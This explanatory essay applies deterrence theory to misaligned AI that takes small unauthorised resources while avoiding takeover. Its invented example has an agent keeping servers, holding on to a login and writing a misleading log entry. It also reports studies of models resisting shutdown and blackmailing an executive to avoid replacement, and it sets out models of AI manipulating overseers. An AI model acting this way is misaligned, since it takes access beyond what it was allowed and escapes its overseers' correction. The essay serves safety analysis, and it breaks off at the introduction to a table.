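# Limited AI Encroachment under Deterrence: Does It Support or Undermine Optimism about AI Risk?

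## What does it mean for an AI to encroach under deterrence, and what is in dispute?

In limited AI encroachment under deterrence, an AI system takes small amounts of computing power, access or influence that nobody gave it, but does not try to seize control because it expects people to shut it down if it tries. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War, when strategists asked whether a threat terrible enough to prevent a nuclear war would also prevent smaller wars, blockades and border incidents. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the same question for AI. Some would take a record of petty misconduct and no attempted coups as a sign that the threat works, while others would expect the misconduct to eventually make the threat ineffective.

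### An invented case

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, to plan its container routes. The company gives the agent 1,000 hours of processor time a week and lets it read the bookings database. One week the agent requests extra servers for a storm forecast and keeps some of them afterwards, which leaves it with 1,030 hours a week. An engineer also lent it a login to the billing system for a single repair, and the agent kept a working copy. The agent's routes are good, and nobody has complained.

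Suppose also that training left the agent with the goal of keeping its route-quality score high by any means, including those the company would forbid. That makes it a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Taking the thirty hours and the login is *encroachment*, because the agent took resources and access that nobody granted it, on a scale well short of takeover. *Takeover* means that one or more AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. A lone route planner could hardly do that, but the definition also covers many systems acting together.

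The company can try to deter the agent by threatening to switch it off. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, defined deterrence as the dictionary does, "to prevent from action by fear of consequences". *Deterrence* here means preventing an act by threatening a loss that outweighs its expected gain. *G* is what the agent expects to gain from an act, *C* is what it would lose by being shut down, and *p* is the probability, as the agent sees it, that the company responds with a shutdown. The threat deters when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. The AI does not need to feel fear for this to work, only to have some aim that it could no longer pursue once it was off.

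That formula describes deterrence by punishment, which attaches a penalty to an act. Deterrence by denial reduces *G* by making the act unlikely to succeed. If the company's scheduler cut off every job at the thousandth hour and borrowed logins expired at midnight, the agent would have little reason to try. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of Schelling's book, lists what a country with enough strength can do without appealing to its enemy's wishes, including denying access and frustrating an intrusion. Shutdown is partly punishment and partly denial, because it deprives the agent of its future and also stops whatever the agent was doing.

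Two further terms concern what the agent believes about the company. A *credible threat* is one that the target expects the other side to carry out if defied. The *response threshold* is the level of misconduct above which overseers would actually shut a system down, which can differ greatly from the level set in written policy. For example, the company's policy may require shutdown after any unauthorised access, but the operations manager would shut the agent down only if it did something like alter payments or copy itself to an outside server, and not for unauthorised use of thirty hours of processor time.

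### Why a threat fit for a catastrophe may not be believed for a trifle

To use invented figures, shutting the agent down would halt route planning for a week and cost the company $2 million, while thirty hours of processor time at two dollars an hour cost it $60. An agent that understands the manager's incentives reasonably well will not expect the manager to spend $2 million to save $60. If the same agent tried to seize the company's systems for good, stopping it would be well worth $2 million to the company, and the agent should expect to be shut down at once. The switch and the wording of the policy are the same in both cases, but *p* falls from nearly one to nearly zero.

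American strategists faced this problem in the 1950s. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced Massive Retaliation, a strategy of threatening nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland to deter any Soviet aggression, including a conventional invasion of Western Europe. Masahiro Kurita explains in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that as the Soviet arsenal grew, carrying out the threat became suicidal for the United States, and its credibility against anything less than a nuclear attack began to weaken. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, Michael Krepon describes the policy as an invitation to call a bluff. He quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder on "a range of minor ventures" that the Soviets could undertake with impunity.

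Snyder gave the argument its standard form in a 1965 essay on the balance of power and the balance of terror. Kurita quotes him as writing that "the greater the stability" of the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". Snyder reasoned that if neither side can destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, and both know it, then whoever starts a nuclear war will suffer devastating retaliation. Neither side therefore expects the other to start one over a conventional attack, so both become "less inhibited about initiating conventional war" and even, Snyder added, about a limited use of nuclear weapons.

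This is the *stability–instability paradox*, the claim that stable deterrence of all-out conflict makes limited conflict more likely. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in the working draft *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, point out that Snyder discussed the logic before it had this name, and that the British military writer Liddell Hart had stated the idea clearly in 1956. They also warn that the name has sometimes been used for related ideas, such as the claim that acquiring nuclear weapons at all leads to more conventional fighting. The standard version concerns how secure existing arsenals are.

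The paradox applies only in part to the shipping company. Snyder had in mind two sides that could each ruin the other, but the route planner cannot ruin its owner, and the owner would lose only a week's revenue by shutting it down. It still holds that a threat loses force against offences that would do the threatener less harm than carrying it out would. In some disputes, a limited response is also worthwhile when the most severe one is not. The journal article *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models two states in a crisis over an asset that neither would launch a deliberate nuclear first strike to keep, though both might fight a conventional war for it. The company's equivalent of the conventional war is to cancel the login and cut the agent's hours.

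Deterrence can still work when *p* is low. If the agent values its continued operation at a million processor hours, a chance of shutdown above 3 in 100,000 is enough to make stealing thirty hours not worth the risk. One school in the Cold War debate, which Kurita, following the scholar Charles Glaser, calls the punitive retaliation school, used similar reasoning. It held that even a slight risk of escalation to all-out nuclear war, which might happen even if neither side wanted it, would be enough to deter a conventional invasion. How much a small chance of a very large loss restrains an AI depends on how much weight that AI gives to small chances.

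### Intrusion by imperceptible degrees

Snyder's argument concerns the size of an offence, while Schelling was interested in a series of small offences, or salami tactics, which he joked in 1966 must have been invented by a child. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his bare feet in it, because he is not yet "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, with no more of him in the water than before. He then wades about at the same depth, and later goes a little deeper, arguing that the depth averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

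On Schelling's account, the tactic works because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. People overlook a minor transgression when litigation would cost too much, and no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Below some threshold the commitment does not operate, and even the threshold "itself is usually unclear". An intruder can therefore test it by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If he meets resistance, he calls it an accident, and if nobody challenges him, he carries on and has a precedent. Where no sharp line separates a small violation from a grave one, he can start below the level that provokes a reaction and increase the intrusion "by imperceptible degrees". Branislav Slantchev's lecture *Credible Commitments* works through the same exercise for Cold War Berlin. A Red Army division arrives to keep things calm, then the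 corridor to the city closes, then East Germany offers to supply the people it has cut off. At each step, the Western governments have to ask whether this one is an invasion.

For the route planner, the equivalent of a convenient accident might be a log entry that lists the spare servers as "pending release". The agent releases them if an engineer asks; otherwise, next week's total is 1,060 hours.

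Each such step is a *fait accompli*, a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must either accept or work to undo. This shifts the burden of acting to the other side. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson 2016) cites an older description of the move as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or else stand down. Before the agent kept the servers, the company only had to maintain its threat. Now someone must open a ticket, interrupt a running job and perhaps explain a late shipment. Schelling coined "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something, as distinct from deterrent threats, which are meant to keep him from starting. He thought compellent threats were harder to arrange because the side making the threat has to move first.

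*Salami tactics* are repeated small faits accomplis, each too minor to provoke a major response. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) models when these tactics benefit the actor, and treats the term as naming a policy rather than an outcome, so a single slice counts if the actor intended to take more. The thirty hours could as easily be sloppy housekeeping by a system with no plan as the start of a campaign, and on the first day the logs would look the same either way.

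Schelling thought the tactic could fail. He suspected that the Korean War began as a probe meant to stay below the threshold for an American response, and that its planners misjudged that threshold. He also suggested that a defender who cannot police every detail should get a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. Where reliable trip-wires are unavailable, he wrote, an "occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve in the long run. A company would be following this advice if it shut down its AI agent over one in every two hundred stray logins, picked at random.

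### Two readings of the same conduct

Here, "optimism about AI risk" means only the belief that misaligned AI is unlikely to disempower people permanently. An optimist in this sense can still expect harm, even a damaging AI incident every month for twenty years, if they put the chance of permanent disempowerment at one in a thousand. Expecting a quiet decade does not make someone an optimist if they also expect an irreversible loss of control after it.

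The reassuring reading goes as follows.

1. People can credibly threaten to shut down an AI that attempts a takeover, and the AI would lose more from shutdown than it expects to gain from the attempt.
2. A misaligned AI will therefore confine itself to acts below the response threshold.
3. Harm from such acts is recoverable. People find it, repair it and tighten their controls.
4. So long as the threat holds, then, misaligned AI is unlikely to disempower people permanently, and small trespasses are roughly what successful deterrence should look like.

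The alarming reading accepts the first two steps and goes on differently.

1. The threat of shutdown leaves acts below the response threshold undeterred, so a misaligned AI will keep committing them.
2. Some of what it gains this way lasts, and adds up.
3. As the gains add up, shutdown becomes harder to carry out, or more costly to the people who would order it, and the threat weakens.
4. An AI that cares enough about the distant future will accept slow progress towards that point.
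5. Limited encroachment is therefore compatible with permanent disempowerment later on, and may be the way to it.

Both arguments predict that, for some time, AIs will commit many small trespasses and attempt no takeover, so counting incidents alone cannot show which argument is right. The arguments differ on four premises.

*Recoverable harm* is harm after which people can still restore their position and their control. Even severe harm can be recoverable. A botched plan that left a port without medicines for a week would be far worse than thirty stolen hours, yet it would be recoverable if the company could still find the fault and correct it. Changing a few characters in the file that determines who may revoke the agent's access might hurt nobody that day and still be unrecoverable. The reassuring reading is correct only if nearly all conduct below the response threshold is recoverable.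 The alarming reading requires that some of this conduct is unrecoverable, or that a series of acts is unrecoverable together even though each would be recoverable alone.

Whether the agent's gains accumulate depends partly on whether anyone reclaims them. If it adds thirty processor hours every week to its original 1,000 and nobody takes them back, it will have 2,560 after a year. If an audit resets it to 1,000 every four weeks, it never gets past 1,120. Audits can correct gains in processor hours and logins more easily than gains in influence or dependence. Suppose the company lets its human planners go because the agent's routes are so good. Shutting the agent down would then cost $20 million instead of $2 million, even though it has taken nothing. On a larger scale, this starts to become *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture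 and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power.

Whether the threat stays credible depends on how much the company would lose by carrying it out. That loss grows as the company becomes more dependent on the agent. The company can reduce it by keeping a backup planner, rehearsing a week without the agent and having smaller penalties available, and it may come out of each incident readier to act than before. The alarming reading assumes that dependence increases the loss faster than these preparations reduce it.

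Slow encroachment also requires patience. An agent's *concern horizon* is how far into the future it cares about the results of its acts. This is often expressed as a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it must wait. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, a reward one year away keeps about 59 per cent of its value. At 0.9 it keeps less than half of one per cent, so a campaign of small encroachments that brings its reward next year is hardly worth starting. The concern horizon is easy to confuse with the *task horizon*, which measures ability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI could finish a month of expert work in one run and care about nothing after the run ends. It would then have the skill for a slow campaign but no reason to begin one.

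## Why would an AI that fears shutdown take a little rather than everything or nothing?

Even an AI patient enough to encroach slowly would do so only if it preferred small trespasses to both behaving well and trying to seize control outright. An AI with a lot to lose from being shut down can still steal, much as people who dread prison still falsify their expense claims.

### What an AI weighs before it breaks the rules

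In a 2025 essay for his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "going rogue" to mean seeking or keeping power in ways that developers did not intend. He counts resources, freedom and social influence as power, so the term covers petty encroachment as well as takeover. He imagines an AI that makes plans and cares about consequences far enough into the future to use whatever it gains. Such an AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option.

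His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. Her *satisfaction* is how much she likes her best honest option, keeping her job at her current salary. Her *ambition* is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false identity. Her *inhibition* is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing the plan would require. Her *failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, which might mean an evening wasted on a locked system or an arrest. The remaining factor is her chance of success, which he sets at about one half.

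An employer can act on any of these, for instance by raising her pay, requiring a second signature on payments or hiring people who hate lying. Carlsmith calls changing what an agent can do "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control", and notes that societies use both to prevent crime. The threat of shutdown works mainly through failure aversion. Carlsmith thinks people should be very careful about making failure worse for an AI, for both ethical and prudential reasons.

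Older arguments about AI risk didn't need most of this reasoning, because they usually imagined a superintelligent AI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, an AI that could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is nearly certain, the AI need not worry about failure. If it has many routes, its inhibitions hardly matter either, because an AI that will not lie can look for a route that involves no lying. The only remaining condition for attempting a takeover is that the AI expects to get more of what it wants by running the world than from its best alternative, and almost any goal gives it some reason to expect that. Ease and variety are separate assumptions, though, since an AI with a single near-certain route might still refuse it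 if that route required killing people.

If an AI can't take over easily, the fact that taking over would be useful doesn't show that it will try. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. One reason for his doubt is that many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and people could use them to guard the newest one. The threat of shutdown matters for AIs that have some chance of winning and a substantial chance of losing.

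### Adding a third option

Comparing the best rogue option with the best honest one doesn't show which rogue option is best. Suppose the shipping company's route planner can comply, encroach or join other systems in a takeover attempt, and that it picks the option with the highest expected value. In this invented example, shutdown is worth 0 to it and compliance is worth 10. Encroachment is worth 13 if the planner avoids shutdown, because the extra processor time adds 3, but it carries a 10 per cent chance of shutdown. A successful takeover would be worth 100, but an attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends in shutdown.

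| Case | Comply | Encroach | Attempt takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 0.90 × 13 = 11.7 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Encroach |
| Encroachment carries a 30% risk of shutdown | 10 | 0.70 × 13 = 9.1 | 5 | Comply |
| Takeover has a 15% chance of success | 10 | 11.7 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | Attempt takeover |

With the starting figures, the threat of shutdown completely deters the agent from attempting a takeover but doesn't deter it from stealing servers. The agent stops stealing when the risk of shutdown passes 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. It switches from stealing to attempting a takeover when the attempt's chance of success passes 11.7 per cent. Its goals are the same in all three rows, so a long record of petty theft without takeover attempts gives the company as much evidence about the agent's odds as about its character.

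The 10 per cent is the chance that the company both notices the theft and responds by shutting the agent down. A 40 per cent chance of noticing and a one-in-four chance of responding, for example, would produce it. If managers keep responding only one time in four, the company has to notice more than 92 per cent of thefts to raise the risk above 3 in 13. If they respond one time in five, even perfect monitoring will not raise it that far.

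Deterring small thefts can also backfire. Suppose a takeover bid has an 11 per cent chance of success, which makes it worth 11 to the agent. The agent still prefers to encroach, which is worth 11.7. If the company now raises the risk of shutdown for encroachment to 30 per cent and changes nothing else, the value of encroachment falls to 9.1. Compliance is still worth 10, so the takeover bid becomes the best option. This happens only when a takeover bid's chance of success is between 10 and 11.7 per cent, a narrow range that depends on the invented figures. Still, it is a reason to make takeover harder before deterring small thefts, or at least at the same time.

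The example leaves out inhibition, which could easily change the first row. Encroachment beats compliance there by only 1.7 points, so if training gave the agent a dislike of misleading log entries worth 2 points, it would leave the servers alone. Small temptations are easier to outweigh than large ones, so even a misaligned AI won't necessarily encroach every time the threat of shutdown leaves it room to do so. However, training may instil a strong aversion to hurting people but hardly any to marking a server "pending release".

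### Why fight when you could trade?

The example also fixes the prize for takeover at 100 and the value of compliance at 10. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for expecting AI takeover, argues that this gap could shrink as AIs become more capable. An easy takeover can still be a bad choice, because an AI strong enough to win a war easily may also be able to get very rich by working within a system of law, trade and compromise. Suppose trade would bring an AI 85 of the 100 points, while a violent takeover would succeed 99 per cent of the time but destroy 20 points' worth of what the AI was trying to take. The takeover has an expected value of 79.2, so the AI does better by trading. Barnett adds that people already live among others who do not share their values, and that if this were enough to cause violent takeovers, history would contain far more attempts.

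This fits easily into Carlsmith's framework. Trade raises satisfaction with the best honest option, and he notes that a damaged world is a less attractive prize. Others have replied that the classic argument assumed takeover would be very easy and very likely to succeed, which already rules out heavy losses. They also object to the emphasis on violence, since AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people hand over control willingly, or lobby for a legal right to release enough waste heat to boil the oceans. Barnett counts the lobbying case as violent and unlawful, at least if it involves bribery, but he does not think it would be very bad in itself for AIs to accumulate nearly all wealth peacefully and lawfully. If people could not reverse this accumulation, it would still be a takeover in the sense used here, and weighing the likely losses from a war would not prevent it.

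Keeping a few servers would not bring the losses of a war, but the prospect of lawful wealth might also deter an AI from doing that, provided shutdown would forfeit the wealth. If encroachment gains the AI 3 points and carries a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, it is worth 0.9 × (*V* + 3), where *V* is the value of compliance. That is less than *V* when *V* exceeds 27. An AI with good lawful prospects would therefore leave the servers alone for the same reason it would not start a war, unless the amount it could safely steal grew with its income.

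### When good behaviour earns nothing

No AI can currently take Barnett's lawful option on its own behalf. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that make them. The company owns all of an AI's time and earnings. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to switch off or retrain the AI, and the law will back the company if the AI resists.

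Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model what follows as a game between humans and AIs of "moderate power", roughly human-level systems that could not be sure of winning a conflict. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Attacks by humans include shutting down and retraining AIs. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

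| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the exact numbers matter less than their order. That order depends on the assumptions that an attacker can gain a great deal, that attacks destroy value, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that mutual attacks destroy the most.

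In this game, humans cannot deter the AI by threatening further punishment. The AI already expects them to destroy or retrain it if they can, so a fine or a criminal penalty cannot leave it worse off. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's observation that capital punishment leaves no room for extra deterrence. Deterrence requires *p* × *C*, the probability of a response times the loss it would add, to exceed *G*, the AI's gain. For an AI that will lose everything anyway, *C* is zero, so even a certain response would not deter it.

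Suppose the route planner learns that the company will replace it next month whatever it does, and that this makes compliance worth nothing. Encroachment loses the 10 points that came from continued work and is worth at most the 3 stolen points, or 2.7 after the 10 per cent risk. A takeover bid still has a 5 per cent chance of success and is still worth 5 points, so it is now the best of the three options, whereas encroachment was the best when the planner expected to keep working.

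Salib and Goldstein do not include small trespasses among the moves they consider. They treat attacks as all-or-nothing because half-measures let the other side regroup, and because an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger coalition. That is a good reason to avoid a limited attack, but it applies less well to acts that nobody notices or thinks worth a shutdown. For example, an AI that keeps thirty processor hours gives its owners little reason to form a coalition.

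It is also debatable how bleak a well-behaved AI's prospects are. A company replaces an AI for being misaligned only if it discovers the misalignment, so an AI that hides its goals may expect years of useful work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it trusts the other to keep it. An AI in such a game has something to lose. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which peace can hold only if the AI would gain less from confrontation than from cooperation.

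As a remedy, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims. Humans and AIs would then each gain more from many small trades than from defeating the other. This would give an AI lawful prospects of the sort Barnett describes, which it would lose if it were shut down.

### Risk aversion and the small, safe theft

Paying an AI to behave could be ruinously expensive. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and sees a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe, will accept nothing less than half the universe to stay loyal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. The suggested utility function is

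*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and *α* measures its aversion to risk. Utility is 0 at no wealth and climbs towards 1 without reaching it. With *α* at 0.01, $1,000 already gives a utility of 0.99995, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing.

Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion would succeed half the time, with failure leaving it nothing. Rebellion is then worth 0.5. People offer it *x* dollars to cooperate, and the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance they will keep their word. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). The two options are equal when e^(−0.01*x*) is 1/51, or *x* = 100 × ln 51, which is about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough for the AI to prefer cooperation. If the AI discounts future pay at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

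Forethought warns against making an AI too risk-averse, because a very risk-averse AI will take a tiny, safe gain over a larger, less certain one. The paper's example is an AI that can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The expected utilities below include rebellion as a third option and assume that any failure leaves the AI with nothing.

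| *α* | Steal $10 (99%) | Cooperate for $394 (51%) | Rebel (50%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.500 | Rebel |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.5001 | 0.5000 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.510 | 0.500 | Steal |

The AI switches from cooperation to theft where 0.99 × (1 − e^(−10*α*)) equals 0.51 × (1 − e^(−394*α*)). When *α* is near 0.07, the last exponential is practically zero, so the right-hand side is 0.51, which makes e^(−10*α*) about 0.485 and *α* about 0.072. At 0.07, cooperation still narrowly beats theft, by 0.510 to 0.498. The safe range of *α* for an offer of $394 therefore runs from about 0.01 to 0.072.

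A bigger offer extends that range downwards but not upwards. Forethought calculates that an AI with an *α* of 0.000001 would cooperate for about $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for a very capable system. A more timid AI already values $394 almost as much as any larger sum, so offering it $3.94 million would not stop it from stealing the $10. A more believable promise would extend the range upwards. If the AI thought there was a 90 per cent chance that people would pay, the switch to theft would come at an *α* of about 0.24 instead of 0.072. Making the theft less likely to succeed has a similar effect.

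So the same caution that keeps an AI from attempting a takeover can incline it to steal small amounts. It may also keep stealing, because with this utility function an agent's wealth does not affect its attitude to risk. If it keeps the first $10 and faces the same choice again, it will steal again.

Forethought considers the worry that paid AIs might save their wages and gradually take control. It replies that ten cents a day adds little to the power of systems that may already be running companies and advising governments, and it compares the payments to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. It also expects a risk-averse AI to avoid risky investments, which would make a fortune very hard to build. This is a fair answer about wages, but it does less to settle what the AIs might do with the companies they may be running.

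Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has limits. An AI that was more confident of winning a rebellion than of getting paid would rebel whatever the offer. Developers also have only imprecise tools for shaping an AI's preferences and cannot set *α* to a chosen value, so Forethought hopes for a rough tendency to prefer modest, likely pay to unlikely conquest. The sevenfold range in the $394 example leaves some room for error, but a developer who knew only that its AI was "risk-averse" would not know whether to expect it to work honestly or steal small amounts.

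### Is human oversight a cost for any goal?

All these calculations treat shutdown as a loss. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that humans' power to override an AI lowers the AI's expected success at almost any goal, however harmless. If *v* is the probability that people intervene and *L* is the average loss from an intervention, the AI's expected loss is *d* = *v* × *L*. Suppose full success is worth 100 points, the probability of intervention is 10 per cent, and an intervention destroys 80 points on average. The AI's expected value is then 92 points. All else equal, anything that makes people less likely to intervene brings the expected value closer to 100.

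The argument is valid, but "any goal" is too strong, and Clark attaches two conditions. The goal must require the AI to keep operating, which excludes a task that the AI can start and leave to run by itself. The AI must also expect that its overseers won't teach it anything about its goal or catch its mistakes. Clark concedes that how often real systems meet this second condition is contested and partly untested. With both conditions attached, he calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions.

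The condition about mistakes excludes many cases. Suppose engineers interrupt the route planner twenty times a year, and each interruption lowers route quality by 1 point. If two of those interruptions catch errors that would have lowered it by 15 points each, oversight produces a net gain of 10 points. Even an agent that cared only about its route-quality score would then want the engineers to stay. It would stop wanting them there if it came to trust its own work more than theirs, or if they began to interrupt it mainly for reasons unrelated to route quality, such as liability.

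An AI whose goal really is human welfare cannot gain by getting rid of humanity. Clark argues that it might still gain by manipulating its overseers. He estimates that they number about 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people, so harming them would hardly reduce total welfare. He accepts that this argument fails if the goal counts everyone's control over how they are governed as part of their welfare, or if it forbids manipulation outright.

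Even where oversight is a cost, that does not tell us what the AI will do about it. It can put up with the cost, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove them. Clark compares each of the last three with simple compliance by the formula

*R* = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*)

where *q* is the chance of success, Δ the part of the loss recovered, *c* the cost of trying, *p* the chance of provoking an intervention and *d*′ what that intervention would cost. Continue the invented case in which *d* is 8. A campaign to persuade overseers to intervene less costs 0.5, has an even chance of recovering 5 points, and has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a response that costs 88. It gains the AI 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.6, or 0.4 points. An attempt to remove humanity with a 5 per cent chance of success loses about 90 points on average. Failure costs the AI everything, and even success would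 cost it, say, 60 points' worth of the electricity, chips and maintenance that people supply.

On these figures the AI prefers quiet influence to compliance, and compliance to a fight. If the probability that people intervened were only 1 per cent, *d* would be 0.8, and an even chance of recovering part of that would not make up for a loss of 0.5, so the AI would comply. An AI therefore has the strongest incentive to weaken oversight when it expects people to intervene. Clark sees the same pattern among employees, firms and state contractors, who almost never remove those they answer to but often lobby them, keep information from them or become too useful to dismiss. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for an AI.

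The formula also evaluates each choice only once, using the current odds. As Clark says, it cannot represent a plan to weaken the overseers first and remove them later. The three-option example has the same limitation, because it keeps the chance that a takeover would succeed at 5 per cent however often the route planner encroaches. If the servers and logins the planner gathered while encroaching raised that chance to 15 per cent, the same threat would no longer deter it from attempting a takeover.

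## When would the threat of shutdown keep AI misconduct small and recoverable?

The servers and logins that the route planner gathers can help it take over only if it still has them when it tries. An optimist expects that by then people will have noticed the theft, stopped the agent and taken everything back.

### The optimistic argument in full

That expectation rests on four premises.

1. AI systems respond to the threat of shutdown, and so do not attempt a takeover that would probably fail.
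2. Overseers notice smaller misconduct while it is still small.
3. Shutdown works. When overseers order it, the system stops, and so does anything it has started running elsewhere.
4. People can restore what the misconduct cost them.

Together these limit how far an AI can get, because it has to start again each time it is caught. Suppose the route planner adds thirty processor hours to its weekly allowance every week, and each week there is a one-in-four chance that an engineer notices, stops the agent and resets the allowance to 1,000 hours. The average spell of theft then lasts four weeks. A four-week spell uses 300 unauthorised hours, which cost $600. Fewer than one spell in 200 reaches a twentieth week, and even twenty weeks of theft would cost only $12,600. These figures assume that an engineer who notices the theft acts on it, which depends more on the company than on the AI.

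Noticing an AI's misconduct, stopping it and repairing the harm would limit the damage even if no threat could influence the AI. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, make this point about a system that seeks power in other ways but does not resist shutdown. They write that the damage "would likely be limited" because people would shut the system down as soon as they noticed what it was doing. The system also would not deceive people to stay on, so it would not hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. They make this remark in their introduction to explain why they study resistance to shutdown, and they do not try to prove it.

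But deterrence and easy shutdown require different attitudes in the AI. The threat of shutdown deters only an AI that would lose something by it, and such an AI has a reason to disable the switch. An AI that does not mind shutdown will leave the switch alone, but the threat gives it no reason to behave. The optimist needs an AI that behaves well to avoid shutdown but does not resist it, like an employee who works hard to keep her job but leaves peacefully if she is dismissed.

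### What current models do when someone tries to shut them down

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the researchers told each model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

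Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure to 67 per cent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2 per cent.

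Researchers at Google DeepMind then rebuilt the experiment and scored it more strictly, counting a run as compliant only if the model ran the next command at once. With no advance instruction about shutdown, their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied in 7 per cent of runs. A warning that it must allow shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. When they told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep running the command, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions removed resistance in o3 and in OpenAI's smaller o4-mini.

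The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle, and the model always complied when the notice came after it had finished the problems. Critics reply that an AI that avoids shutdown to finish its work is already following the reasoning that makes shutdown a setback for almost any goal. They argue that current models just rank explicit instructions higher than finishing the work, and that nobody can write instructions in advance against every kind of misconduct that would help an AI reach its goal. Both accounts fit the data. On either account, the result is encouraging evidence that shutdown works but weak evidence that the threat of it deters, since the models stopped because they were clearly told to.

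In another experiment, an approaching shutdown led to misconduct. In research published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. The researchers tested sixteen models, according to Willison (*Agentic Misalignment*). VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent among leading models in the version where the model's goals conflicted with the company's. Fortune (2025) reported that most models were willing to let the executive die in a more extreme scenario. Most also blackmailed him when the replacement had exactly the same goals as they did and nothing else put them in conflict with the company.

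Deterrence played no part in this scenario. The executive had already decided to replace the model, so it had nothing left to lose, like the route planner that the company was going to replace regardless of its conduct. For the threat to deter, a company must make the AI's future depend on its conduct. The company should also withdraw a system's access before announcing the system's retirement. Lynch and colleagues wrote in *Agentic Misalignment* that they knew of no such case in real use at the time, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

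Newer models usually stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of AI agents partway through programming tasks, inserted an order to stop and recorded how seven models responded. They ran 63,000 tests, using six wordings of the order and ten positions in each recording. A digital signature let the model check that the order came from its operator. Models postponed, refused or ignored the order in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of standard coding problems (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers.

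The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers planted false orders in files and query results that the agent read.

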